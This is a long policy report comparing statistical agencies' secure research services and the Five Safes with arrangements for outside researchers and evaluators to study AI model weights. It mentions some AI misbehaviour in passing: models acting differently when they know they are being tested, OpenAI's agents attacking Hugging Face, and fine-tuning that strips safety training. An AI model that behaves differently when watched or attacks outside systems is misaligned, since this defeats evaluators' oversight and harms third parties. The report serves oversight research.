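# Secure research data services and the Five Safes as precedents for giving outsiders access to AI model weights

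## What secure research services do and what the Five Safes are

Secure research services are facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential data without receiving a copy, so the data stays under the control of the body that holds it. Statistical offices, health bodies and universities run them under names such as research data centre, safe haven and trusted research environment. The Five Safes is the usual framework for describing their security controls, which it groups under projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The services are a possible precedent for AI developers, who have a comparable problem when outsiders want to study a model closely and the developer does not want to release a copy.

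### Why agencies do not simply publish the records

Secure research services handle microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms, with one row for each. With microdata, an economist can follow the same workers from one employer to the next and compare those whose plant closed with those whose plant stayed open, which is impossible with published averages such as the average wage in a county.

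The same detail makes the records risky to publish. Even with the names deleted, a neighbour can find the row for the only 61-year-old surgeon in a small town and read the rest of it. Statisticians call it disclosure when confidential information about an identifiable person or firm reaches someone not entitled to it. The US Census Bureau, in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), distinguishes three forms. A reader may identify someone in a released file, learn something sensitive about that person from it, or estimate a characteristic such as income more accurately than before. Merely revealing that a firm is in the data typically counts as disclosure too. Totals can also disclose information. If a town has two steelworks and an agency publishes their combined sales, each owner can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

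Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to reveal individual answers, and the bureau says people would stop answering surveys if they saw their answers published. It therefore reduces the detail or accuracy of the figures it publishes, but how it should do so is in dispute. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion", the deliberate blurring of figures that the bureau had used for decades. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, reproduces the order, which makes coarsening (rounding, grouping, reporting in ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression (withholding figures) as a last resort.

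Data users objected at once. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Beth Jarosz, vice president of the Association of Public Data Users, pointed out that some counties have only a couple of hundred residents and might vanish from the published data. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the association blames the order for indefinitely delaying the American Community Survey's one-year figures. The department's spokesperson answered that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Some loss is unavoidable once the data are public, and the two sides disagree about whether blurred figures or missing ones are worse.

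A secure research service restricts access to detailed data instead of removing the detail. The custodian, the body that holds the protected object and is responsible for it, sets the restrictions.

### One project, from application to released table

The main US network of this kind is the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). The Census Bureau manages them, and partner institutions, mostly universities and Federal Reserve Banks, house them. Suppose an economist at an American university wants to study plant closures using the bureau's linked records of employers and employees.

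She first submits a proposal through a web portal that serves all 16 principal federal statistical agencies and units. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, she must show that her purpose is statistical, that public data cannot answer her question, and that the work will benefit the bureau's own programmes. At least two subject experts read the proposal, and other staff check the disclosure risk and whether the data exist. The bureau sets itself a limit of twelve weeks, but outside bodies that supplied some of the data may add their own review.

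Once the project is approved, she applies for clearance, which involves fingerprints, a background investigation, an interview and an oath of confidentiality that binds her for life. The bureau advises researchers to allow at least three to four months for this. If the project review took its full twelve weeks, she waits about half a year in total before seeing any records.

She then works in a locked laboratory on or near a campus, at a thin client, a computer that only displays what a distant server sends and passes back her keystrokes and mouse movements. The records are stored on servers in Bowie, Maryland, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. She has the usual statistical software but no internet access. Staff log what she does on the system, and the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* says that the Department of Commerce monitors the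 room by camera. Some projects qualify for remote access to the same virtual desktop from an approved home office, but new researchers start in the laboratory.

A researcher may not write down a result and take it home. She must submit the table she wants to publish, along with a memo on the samples behind it and statistics showing how many people or firms each estimate is based on. An administrator at her centre checks the submission, a disclosure avoidance officer reviews it, and the Census Bureau emails her the cleared file. She should allow six weeks for this. The bureau requires projects to favour regression estimates, which summarise a relationship across a whole sample, and will not approve large cross-tabulations that the proposal did not describe.

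### Other services

Services differ considerably in how directly researchers can access the records. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, the successor to the laboratory for which the Five Safes was invented. Health bodies tend to call their facilities safe havens. One of these, the SAIL (Secure Anonymised Information Linkage) Databank in Wales, specialises in linking records about the same person from different sources without using the person's name. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' records, gives researchers less direct access. They write code that the platform runs on records they never browse.

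The NORC Data Enclave hosts data for other organisations in a workspace that researchers can reach remotely. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, opened it in 2006. *Enclave Evolution*, a promotional anniversary piece from NORC, traces the idea to the economist Julia Lane, who was tired of choosing between files stripped of their analytical value and trips of hundreds of miles to a secure site. NORC claims the enclave has had more than 100 clients and more than 1,000 researchers to date.

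### Where the Five Safes came from

Felix Ritchie devised the framework at the ONS in the winter of 2002/2003. He also co-wrote its fullest history, *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), which matters where the paper defends the framework against its critics. At the start of 2003 the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual research data centre, later known as the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a four-part scheme for thinking about the centre's security: projects, people, settings and outputs.

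The original list did not include data, because the laboratory existed to give access to highly detailed records and so had little to decide about how much detail to offer. By 2008 the ONS wanted the scheme to cover everything it released, including files anyone could download. An agency can control only the level of detail in those files, so "safe data" was added to the list. People kept calling the scheme the "VML security model", after the laboratory, until a New Zealand researcher suggested a more general name in the early 2010s.

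The late renaming has confused some accounts of the framework's history. A UK government summary, *The Five Safes Framework* (2025), dates the framework to the 2010s. NORC writes that it built its enclave on the Five Safes and lists all five, although in 2006 there were only four and they did not yet have that name. The framework has become widely used only recently. Green and Ritchie counted 2 references to it in academic literature from 2014 and 96 in literature from 2022. Statistical offices in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now use it to describe their research data centres.

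### The five questions

Each "safe" stands for a question the custodian must answer about a proposed use of the data. All five questions applied to the economist at the FSRDC.

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Her proposal had to establish that.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust this researcher to use the data properly? Hence the background check, the oath and the annual training.
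- Safe settings: how far does the place of work itself prevent misuse and catch mistakes? The thin client and the missing internet connection belong here.
- Safe data: do the records contain enough detail for the project, and no more than it needs? She could open only the datasets named in her approved proposal.
- Safe outputs: could the results themselves give somebody away? The six-week review exists to find out.

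Custodians adapt the wording of the questions to their own needs. NORC asks whether the user can be trusted. OpenSAFELY, in *Safe data access*, asks whether researchers have appropriate training and understand their role in protecting data, which is easier to check.

### Controls set together

Green and Ritchie treat each of the Five Safes as a control that the custodian can tighten or loosen. They reject the reading, suggested by the word "safe", that an arrangement must pass five tests. One or more controls may be missing altogether, provided the combination is adequate. They illustrate this with three ways of releasing the same dataset.

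| Control | Public file | Licensed download | Secure room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Online application | Application with human review |
| People | None | Licence terms | Compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Outputs | None | None | Staff review every output |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Reduced, for example little geographical detail | Direct identifiers such as names removed |

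Protection in the public file depends entirely on the data themselves, because the custodian cannot control who opens the file, where, or why. In the secure room, the other four controls are strong enough that the records can stay almost intact. The licensed download falls between the two. The custodian has some confidence in its users but expects them to make mistakes that nobody will catch, so it removes some detail beforehand.

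Real services can fall anywhere between these columns. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US agency, offered both public and licensed files under terms set out in its 2020 *Statistical Standards Program*. The agency recoded or deleted anything in the public files that could identify a respondent. The licensed files kept more detail, and to borrow them a university or firm had to justify its need, sign a contract and accept unannounced inspections of the researcher's office. These conditions gave NCES much more control over the setting than the online guidance in the table provides.

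Setting the controls jointly helps the designers of a service because they can plan each control by assuming, at first, that the others will be adequate. The person planning the project can assume that engineers will build a suitable computer system, and the engineers can assume that somebody will train the users. The designers must then check the controls together to see whether these assumptions hold, because a training course that works well for a locked room may be inadequate for people working at home.

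This is also why the strengths of the five cannot simply be added up. Green and Ritchie put it in notation, with only two controls for simplicity. If people and settings protected the data independently, one could write

safe use = f(people, setting)

and trade a little of one against a little of the other. They argue that the true form is closer to

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

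where the bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system protects the data depends on what its users know. OpenSAFELY describes the five as "independent dimensions", which is a fair account of how to plan for them and a misleading one of how they protect anything.

Considering the Five Safes together can also change where a custodian looks for a remedy. One group of researchers found disclosure risks in the results of remote job systems, where users send in code and get output back, and proposed restricting the output. Ritchie replied that the weak point was the users, and that controls on them might do more good. Neither side could settle such a question by measurement, because the five have no common unit. Green and Ritchie accept this and call the framework explicitly subjective, while some critics have called it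 a box-ticking exercise.

The controls have no fixed order, but Ritchie has suggested leaving the data until last. Once the custodian knows who wants the records, for what purpose and in what setting, it can adjust the level of detail in the data to suit. This works only if the protected object can be produced in more and less detailed versions, as microdata can.

### The same five questions for an AI model

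Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

An AI company that holds weights is also a custodian, and it could ask the same five questions about an outside researcher who wants to work with them. It would have to work out which of the five controls still offer protection when the protected object is a model. The literature on the framework offers little direct help. Green and Ritchie restrict their account to public-sector research uses such as producing statistics, and set AI modelling aside as an operational use with different challenges. They do cite a 2022 review by Jefferson and colleagues, which concluded that services can handle AI models within the existing five headings. But that review dealt with models as outputs, which researchers train on confidential records inside a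 secure service and then want to take out, with the danger that a model contains information about patients. An AI company would need to keep the model itself inside, and the outputs would be whatever a researcher learns by studying it.

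## What outsiders need model weights for, and what access they get

Outsiders can do much of their research on an AI model using only the product that customers use. For example, a researcher can test whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men by sending it a few thousand questions and comparing the answers. Other research requires weight access, which means being able to look inside the model or change it, but researchers often don't need a copy of the weights to do this.

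### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access is sending prompts. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that audits limited to prompting are weak. An auditor learns about failures only on the inputs she tries, and she cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that the company runs in front of it. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found with OpenAI that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Some researchers get more access than customers and may read a model's raw chain of thought (the working it produces before its answer) or query a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), but they still work only with text.

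A researcher with deeper access can read activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every word. For example, she can record them to look for a pattern that accompanies false answers, then check for that pattern in conversations where a falsehood wouldn't be apparent from the text. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the output. Auditors can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

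Fine-tuning shows what a model could do if other people modified it. Safety training can stop a model from displaying a dangerous ability without removing it, and a little further training may bring the ability out again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and notes that standard tests often miss the damage. Outsiders don't need a copy of the weights to fine-tune a model. Developers have sold fine-tuning as a service in which the customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to the result.

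Someone who holds a copy of the weights can do all of this, and can also rewrite the software that runs the model or repeat an experiment after the company has withdrawn the model. They can work unobserved, and so can anyone who steals the copy. A thief can run and alter the model indefinitely, and can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall published weights, which Özcan and colleagues write come with "no undo button".

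Many projects need much less than a copy of the weights. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager classified the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed researchers about their needs. They found that too little access often held research back, but that the amount needed varied greatly between research areas. They recommended research APIs, which would let outsiders' programs query a model on the developer's servers and get more back than the public does. Each project would receive only as much access as it needed, as under "safe data".

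Both papers predate the widespread use of models as agents, which receive a goal and some tools and work out the steps themselves. Apollo Research (2026) argues that agents' behaviour is harder to predict, verify or contain, so tests for loss of control have to be rigorous and hard to game. Evaluators now also want access to the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in October 2026 that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Casper and colleagues had also asked for documentation, code and training data. By autumn 2026 evaluators were seriously negotiating over these things, because they can't find out whether training rewarded deception without looking at the training records.

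### What outsiders can use in late 2026

Developers are still largely free to decide whether to give outsiders deep access. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, write that developers sometimes give trusted organisations more access than the public gets. They name METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They add that the level of access varies and can be insufficient, though they were writing for Tinfoil, which sells secure computing for such audits and so has a commercial interest in this claim. The UK institute has published vllm-lens, a tool for recording activations, so it evidently has the expertise to study a model's internals. This does not show that any developer lets the institute use the tool on a closed model.

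In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the outside evaluator METR's access had begun. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Most of the terms of access are in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

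| Evaluator | What it can use | Main limits | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Began by 15 October; published an assessment on 5 November |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish | Under way |
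| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, with monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal | Agreement announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to | Agreement announced; no start date given |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought | No published results on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December |
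| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Agreement announced |

Most of this access consists of prompting models while seeing more than ordinary users can, plus documents and conversations. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes "model checkpoints", which are sets of weights. The individual agreements, however, describe sampling from checkpoints or sending them queries. Goodfire is the exception, because its task is to analyse model internals. Reuters mentions neither activations nor fine-tuning in its account of METR's access at Anthropic, and the ban on seeing the architecture would make activations awkward to share, because the number of activations at each layer reveals part of the architecture.

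The terms also don't suggest that evaluators will take copies of the weights away. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols.

Critics have focused on how far OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are clearly right that the programme does not match the wording of the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes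 the programme and the choice of assessors.

The economist's access at the FSRDC was just as narrow, but the Census Bureau has little at stake in what she discovers about plant closures. OpenAI is deciding what people may see when they judge OpenAI itself. It has accepted some limits on that power. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

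Outsiders need enough time as well as permission. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's team of six will have four months.

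Outsiders also need to be able to publish their results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

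### Testing a model that neither side shows the other

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried a different arrangement, in which the evaluator never enters the company. It ran a trial in 2024 with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Such an institute may hold test questions about biological weapons that it does not want a company to see, and a company could spoil any test by training its model on the questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a procedure that would hide Anthropic's weights from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic.

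The procedure relies on a secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware signs a record of the software the enclave is running, so both sides can check that it is the software they agreed to run.

1. Each side posts a mock version of its asset, with the right format and invented contents. A researcher writes the test code against the mocks.
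2. Anthropic and the institute each read the code and sign it if they approve.
3. The enclave receives the real model and the real questions through an encrypted channel, runs the approved code and sends the results to the researcher. It then shuts down and erases what is left.

GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so no real secrets were at stake. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Of that, 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the results. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says only that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in place.

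The code only queried the model, so the trial offers no evidence on recording activations or fine-tuning. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a company would usually want to hide. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between them could leak proprietary information. Beers and Toner are more confident, writing that scaling up will take significant engineering but that the foundational research problems have been addressed. However, the people who ran the trial list timing leaks as a problem that still needs research, and their caution on this point seems more justified.

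Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since filled part of the gap. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it recorded activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, inside secure enclaves on eight chips. The security added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. Nearly all of the difference arose because the recording tool makes the computer send instructions to the chips one at a time, and every exchange between them must be encrypted. A better tool could avoid some of this slowdown. The test helps show how much the security slows the work, but because GLM-5.1's weights are already public, it provides little evidence about whether the enclave would withstand a determined thief.

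### Who has made the comparison with data services

OpenMined's method comes directly from work on confidential data. Beers and Toner note that the organisation also helps the statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. Its workflow for AI models, in which researchers send in code, resembles OpenSAFELY's, but it has no independent gatekeeper, because the model's owner may refuse any question. Beers and Toner consider this a weakness and suggest legislation as a backstop. They point to a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

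The European Union already has a law of this type for social media. Its Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" access to platforms' data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep data secure. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examined how platforms were complying at the end of 2024 and found few formal programmes. X, for example, had closed its academic scheme in 2023 and sent researchers to its standard paid service. The paper recommends secure enclaves and graduated levels of trust, and cites Casper and colleagues on the need to see inside AI systems. But the Act's right of access covers only platforms' data, so an academic could not use it to demand a model's activations.

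Özcan and colleagues apply the comparison to weights themselves, in a paper dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. They think open release may remain appropriate for most models. For frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but would clearly benefit science, they recommend "verified-access programs" that let only credentialed researchers download the weights. Their precedents are dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which stores health data from half a million volunteers and has had a security incident of its own. They make the comparison in a single sentence, where they say that these repositories admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards.

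Statistical agencies vet researchers and reserve secure rooms for their most sensitive records. Özcan and colleagues keep the vetting but propose nearly the reverse for AI models. Vetted researchers would download the riskiest models, while sandboxes, where people use a model without reaching its weights, would serve broader and less risky work. One careless download would cause the irreversible loss that the paper warns about elsewhere. The dangerous models need the sandbox, because it is much closer to a secure research service.

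Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators can also be compared with those of research data services, because they have three tiers. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Statistical offices usually check results more strictly when researchers have closer access to the records, whereas Anthropic gives the evaluators with the most access more freedom to publish than those with the least, presumably because both depend on how much the company trusts them.

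### A project for testing the controls

Three academics with no connection to an AI company are a harder case than an invited evaluator. They might want to know whether a closed frontier model's activations show when it is giving a false answer because it was told to, and whether that signal survives further training. They would record activations on 10,000 prompts, half asking for an honest answer and half for a misleading one.

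With the recordings they will train linear probes, which are simple classifiers. A probe multiplies each activation by a number it has learned, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations at one layer of the model, the probe learns the w's and b, and a score above zero means "false answer". The academics will then fine-tune the model briefly, record its activations again and check whether the old probes still work. They plan to publish the probes and some plots.

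The size of the recordings depends on how many layers and words are saved. If each layer produces 10,000 activations per word, saving one layer at the last word of each of 10,000 prompts yields 100 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes at two bytes each. Saving 100 layers at every word of 500-word prompts yields 10 terabytes. A published probe for one layer would contain only 10,001 numbers, though counting them would reveal the layer's width.

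The academics could do the whole project today on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.1, but they would not learn whether the result holds for the closed model. To find that out, they need to read the closed model's activations and fine-tune it. They can do both on the developer's machines without holding a copy of the weights.

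## Approving projects and limiting their purpose

Somebody would have to approve the three academics' project and decide how closely they must keep to it before they could record any activations. Statistical agencies have long done both, and the American agencies publish their procedures in detail.

### What an applicant has to write

Until 2022 each federal statistical agency had its own application process, so a researcher trusted by one agency might have to start again at another. Congress ordered a common process in 2018. *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (Young, 2022), a directive from the White House budget office, put it into effect with a single form, shared criteria and a right of appeal. Each agency still decides on requests for its own data, and the directive does not require any agency to open a particular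 dataset.

The economist who wants to study plant closures would begin with the administrator of her nearest centre. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she should expect to send an overview of two or three pages and then redraft the full proposal several times with the administrator's help. The centre's director must also agree to host her. The application she finally submits through the portal has to include:

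- every dataset she wants, with the years and her reasons for needing them
- a plan for linking the records, stating whether she will match people, plants or firms
- the general form of the equations she will estimate, and the source of each main variable
- the results she expects to take out, including any for areas smaller than the whole country
- a timeline that ties each task to a benefit for the bureau.

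The bureau accepts that a researcher cannot know every detail in advance, so she need not list every variable or fix the exact form of her equations. But she must tell reviewers enough to judge the risk. If she plans to adjust for detailed industry, for example, the bureau encourages her to promise not to publish the separate estimate for each industry, since some would describe only a handful of firms.

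### What reviewers may refuse

All the agencies apply the *Criteria for the Review and Disposition of Applications* from the Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal. They consider whether the project has a statistical purpose, whether it needs confidential data, and whether the proposed use fits what respondents were told when they gave the information. They also consider whether the applicant has the skills for the project and whether the agency has the staff and computers to support it.

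The broadest criterion is public trust. An agency may refuse a project that it thinks could endanger its mission or its ability to collect data, even if the research is sound. At the Census Bureau, the law also prohibits projects with regulatory or commercial purposes, and the bureau's own policy prohibits bringing in data that would reveal people's party affiliation. The bureau warns that it may turn down work on sensitive topics or populations, which it does not list, and it expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations.

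The subject experts, disclosure staff and the bureau's Policy Coordination Office all review the application. The *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) lists three possible outcomes: "Approved", "Not Approved" and "Changes Needed". Agencies use "Changes Needed" when an application fails the criteria but could meet them with minor adjustments.

### The benefit to the bureau

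The economist's research must mainly benefit the Census Bureau's programmes because of the law under which the bureau admits her. Title 13 of the US Code lets the bureau use temporary staff, including employees of private organisations, to help with its work, and outside researchers count as temporary staff. The bureau tells researchers that nobody has a right to such an appointment.

The bureau recognises 13 kinds of benefit, such as improving the quality of its data, finding errors in its industry codes or showing that a survey omits something important. One benefit is enough for a project that doesn't use federal tax information. A project that does needs at least two, from a shorter list of nine, and the Internal Revenue Service also reviews it. The Census Bureau says most of its business data contain tax information, so the economist would probably face the stricter test.

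She could meet it without distorting her research. One accepted benefit is describing the characteristics of the population, and new estimates of what displaced workers earn would qualify. For the second, she could check whether plants that seem to have closed had only changed owners. The Census Bureau cites similar projects that compared its business register with outside records of mergers and reported the mismatches to its staff.

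Most proposals claim the population benefit, so the test excludes less academic research than its wording suggests. It may still be a substantial obstacle. Slides from Georgetown FSRDC (2019) report approval rates of 70 per cent for the Census Bureau, which weighed benefit heavily, and nearly 100 per cent for the National Center for Health Statistics, which did not require it. The figures are old and rounded, and the two agencies attract different projects, so the benefit test may explain only part of the gap.

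The Census Bureau also makes sure that it receives what the researcher promised. She must write at least one technical report for its staff and one working paper, and certify at the end which benefits she delivered. The bureau withholds her final results until she submits the certificate.

### The British test of public good

Under Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, public authorities may share de-identified data for research if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the project, the researchers and the body that processes the data. The Authority's code of practice requires the project to be in the public interest and lists ways to meet that test, such as providing evidence for public policy, extending knowledge of social or economic trends, or challenging existing research, including official statistics.

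The Authority's Research Accreditation Panel oversees these decisions, and the Authority publishes a register of accredited projects. A department that holds tax or benefit records therefore does not decide alone whether a study of them is worthwhile. It can still refuse to share them, because the Act allows departments to share data but does not require them to. The separation between data holder and approver is weaker for data held by the ONS, which is the Authority's own executive office.

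An AI company could adopt the public-interest test more safely than the American benefit test. If researchers had to help the company's programmes, those who wanted to improve its products would qualify more easily than those who wanted to know whether the products were dangerous.

### Holding a project to its question

The Census Bureau enforces the approved purpose mainly by controlling what enters and leaves a project's workspace. Each project has its own workspace on the server, even if the same researcher works on several. Researchers cannot load files themselves, so Bureau staff do it for them. If a file was not in the proposal, the researcher must first explain how it serves the approved benefits.

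Agencies differ in how finely they divide the data. Applicants who use the SAP Portal to request data from the health statistics centre or three other agencies may have to specify the variables they need. The Census Bureau asks for datasets and years, so the economist may receive columns she never uses. But she is not allowed to keep the public version of a survey next to the confidential records behind it, because comparing the two could reveal how the bureau disguises its public files.

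Inside the workspace, the purpose limit depends largely on the researcher following the rules. Casually browsing the records is illegal, but the statistical software will still run a regression on an unapproved question. The Census Bureau can stop her from using the answer, because she must explain how any results she wants to take out fit her proposal, and the bureau will not release anything outside the proposal's scope. She also may not discuss uncleared results with anyone outside a secure facility, even a colleague on the same project.

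If the economist has an idea partway through that goes beyond the approved proposal, she must apply for an expansion of scope or submit a new proposal. Expansions are rare, and the bureau allows at most two per project. She would normally have to finish the extra work by the original end date. Modifying an application can delay access to data even when the change is permitted, according to a project report for America's DataHub, a federally sponsored research consortium. However, the bureau automatically adds new years of an approved dataset.

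### Writing the application for the AI project

The three academics could fill in much of this form because they have a clear question, a reason for needing the closed model and a definite list of outputs.

The academics could not list the parts of the model they need the way a health researcher lists variables. An agency can leave income out of a file and still supply age and diagnosis. But a developer has no reliable way to supply the parts of a model that handle true and false answers without also supplying its ability to write software or explain chemistry, because the same weights contribute to all of them. A recording of activations is just as hard to narrow, because it holds whatever the model computed about a text at the recorded layer. The academics may find patterns in it that have nothing to do with honesty.

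The company would have to limit what the academics do with the model instead.

| What the approval fixes | A reasonable setting for this project | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named version, available until the project ends | All the abilities of that version |
| Layers | Every layer in a first pass, then the most useful one | Patterns unrelated to the question |
| Prompts | Factual questions on agreed topics | Whether the result holds for excluded topics |
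| Training | Examples checked in advance and a maximum number of steps | Accidental damage to safeguards |
| Computing time | Enough for two sets of recordings and the training, with a margin | What the researchers use it for |

The layer limit would have to work in stages, because the academics cannot know beforehand which layer carries the clearest signal. They could first save all 100 layers at only the last word of each prompt, which would produce 10 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes, compared with 10 terabytes for every word. They could then pick a layer from that recording and seek permission to study it more closely. Limiting them to one version matters because they might work out what the developer had changed in training by comparing recordings from two successive versions, a kind of risk the Census Bureau would recognise.

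A cap on training steps would offer limited protection, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The company would also need to inspect the training examples and guard the altered model as closely as the original. A cap on computing time is better suited to preventing bulk copying. Two runs of 10,000 prompts at 500 words each come to 10 million words, so a request to process a hundred times as much would need explaining, because it could be an attempt at distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first.

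Exploratory research fits the procedure less well. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, sometimes record activations without a hypothesis and look for patterns. The Census Bureau's practice partly addresses this, because it approves methods and kinds of output without knowing the results. But the economist knows in advance which relationships she will estimate. Suppose the academics look for a sign of false answers and instead find a sign that the model has recognised a test. Under the bureau's rule, the custodian could refuse to release this finding as outside the approved question. A company that copied the rule could suppress the project's most important finding while following its own procedure. Approval for exploratory work should therefore cover a broad subject, such as deception, and let researchers report unexpected safety problems wherever they find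 them.

### Who should decide

Statistical agencies are not usually the subject of the research they approve. When a project does study the Census Bureau, the bureau has reason to welcome the scrutiny, and several of its 13 benefits involve finding fault with its work. An economist who discovers that the business register misses mergers, for example, has told the bureau something it wants to know. Some of her evidence may remain in a confidential technical report, but the bureau has no sales to lose if she publishes the rest.

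An AI company has much more at stake. If the academics found that a model's internal signs of dishonesty disappear after brief fine-tuning, customers might hesitate and regulators might ask questions. The public-trust criterion would be dangerous here because a company could use it to refuse any study likely to embarrass it. A statistical agency, by contrast, has a public reason to protect its reputation, since if it loses public trust it may lose the survey answers on which everyone's research depends.

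In the American system, access also depends heavily on the custodian's willingness, even though a statute prescribes the process. The *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the SAP Portal, records that four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets in 2025. According to the portal, the education statistics agency was still not accepting applications in June 2026, so a right of appeal was of little use to researchers who wanted its data.

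### Regulators as gatekeepers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act takes project approval away from the company that holds the data. It is the closest legal precedent for outside research on AI companies' models, although it was written for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

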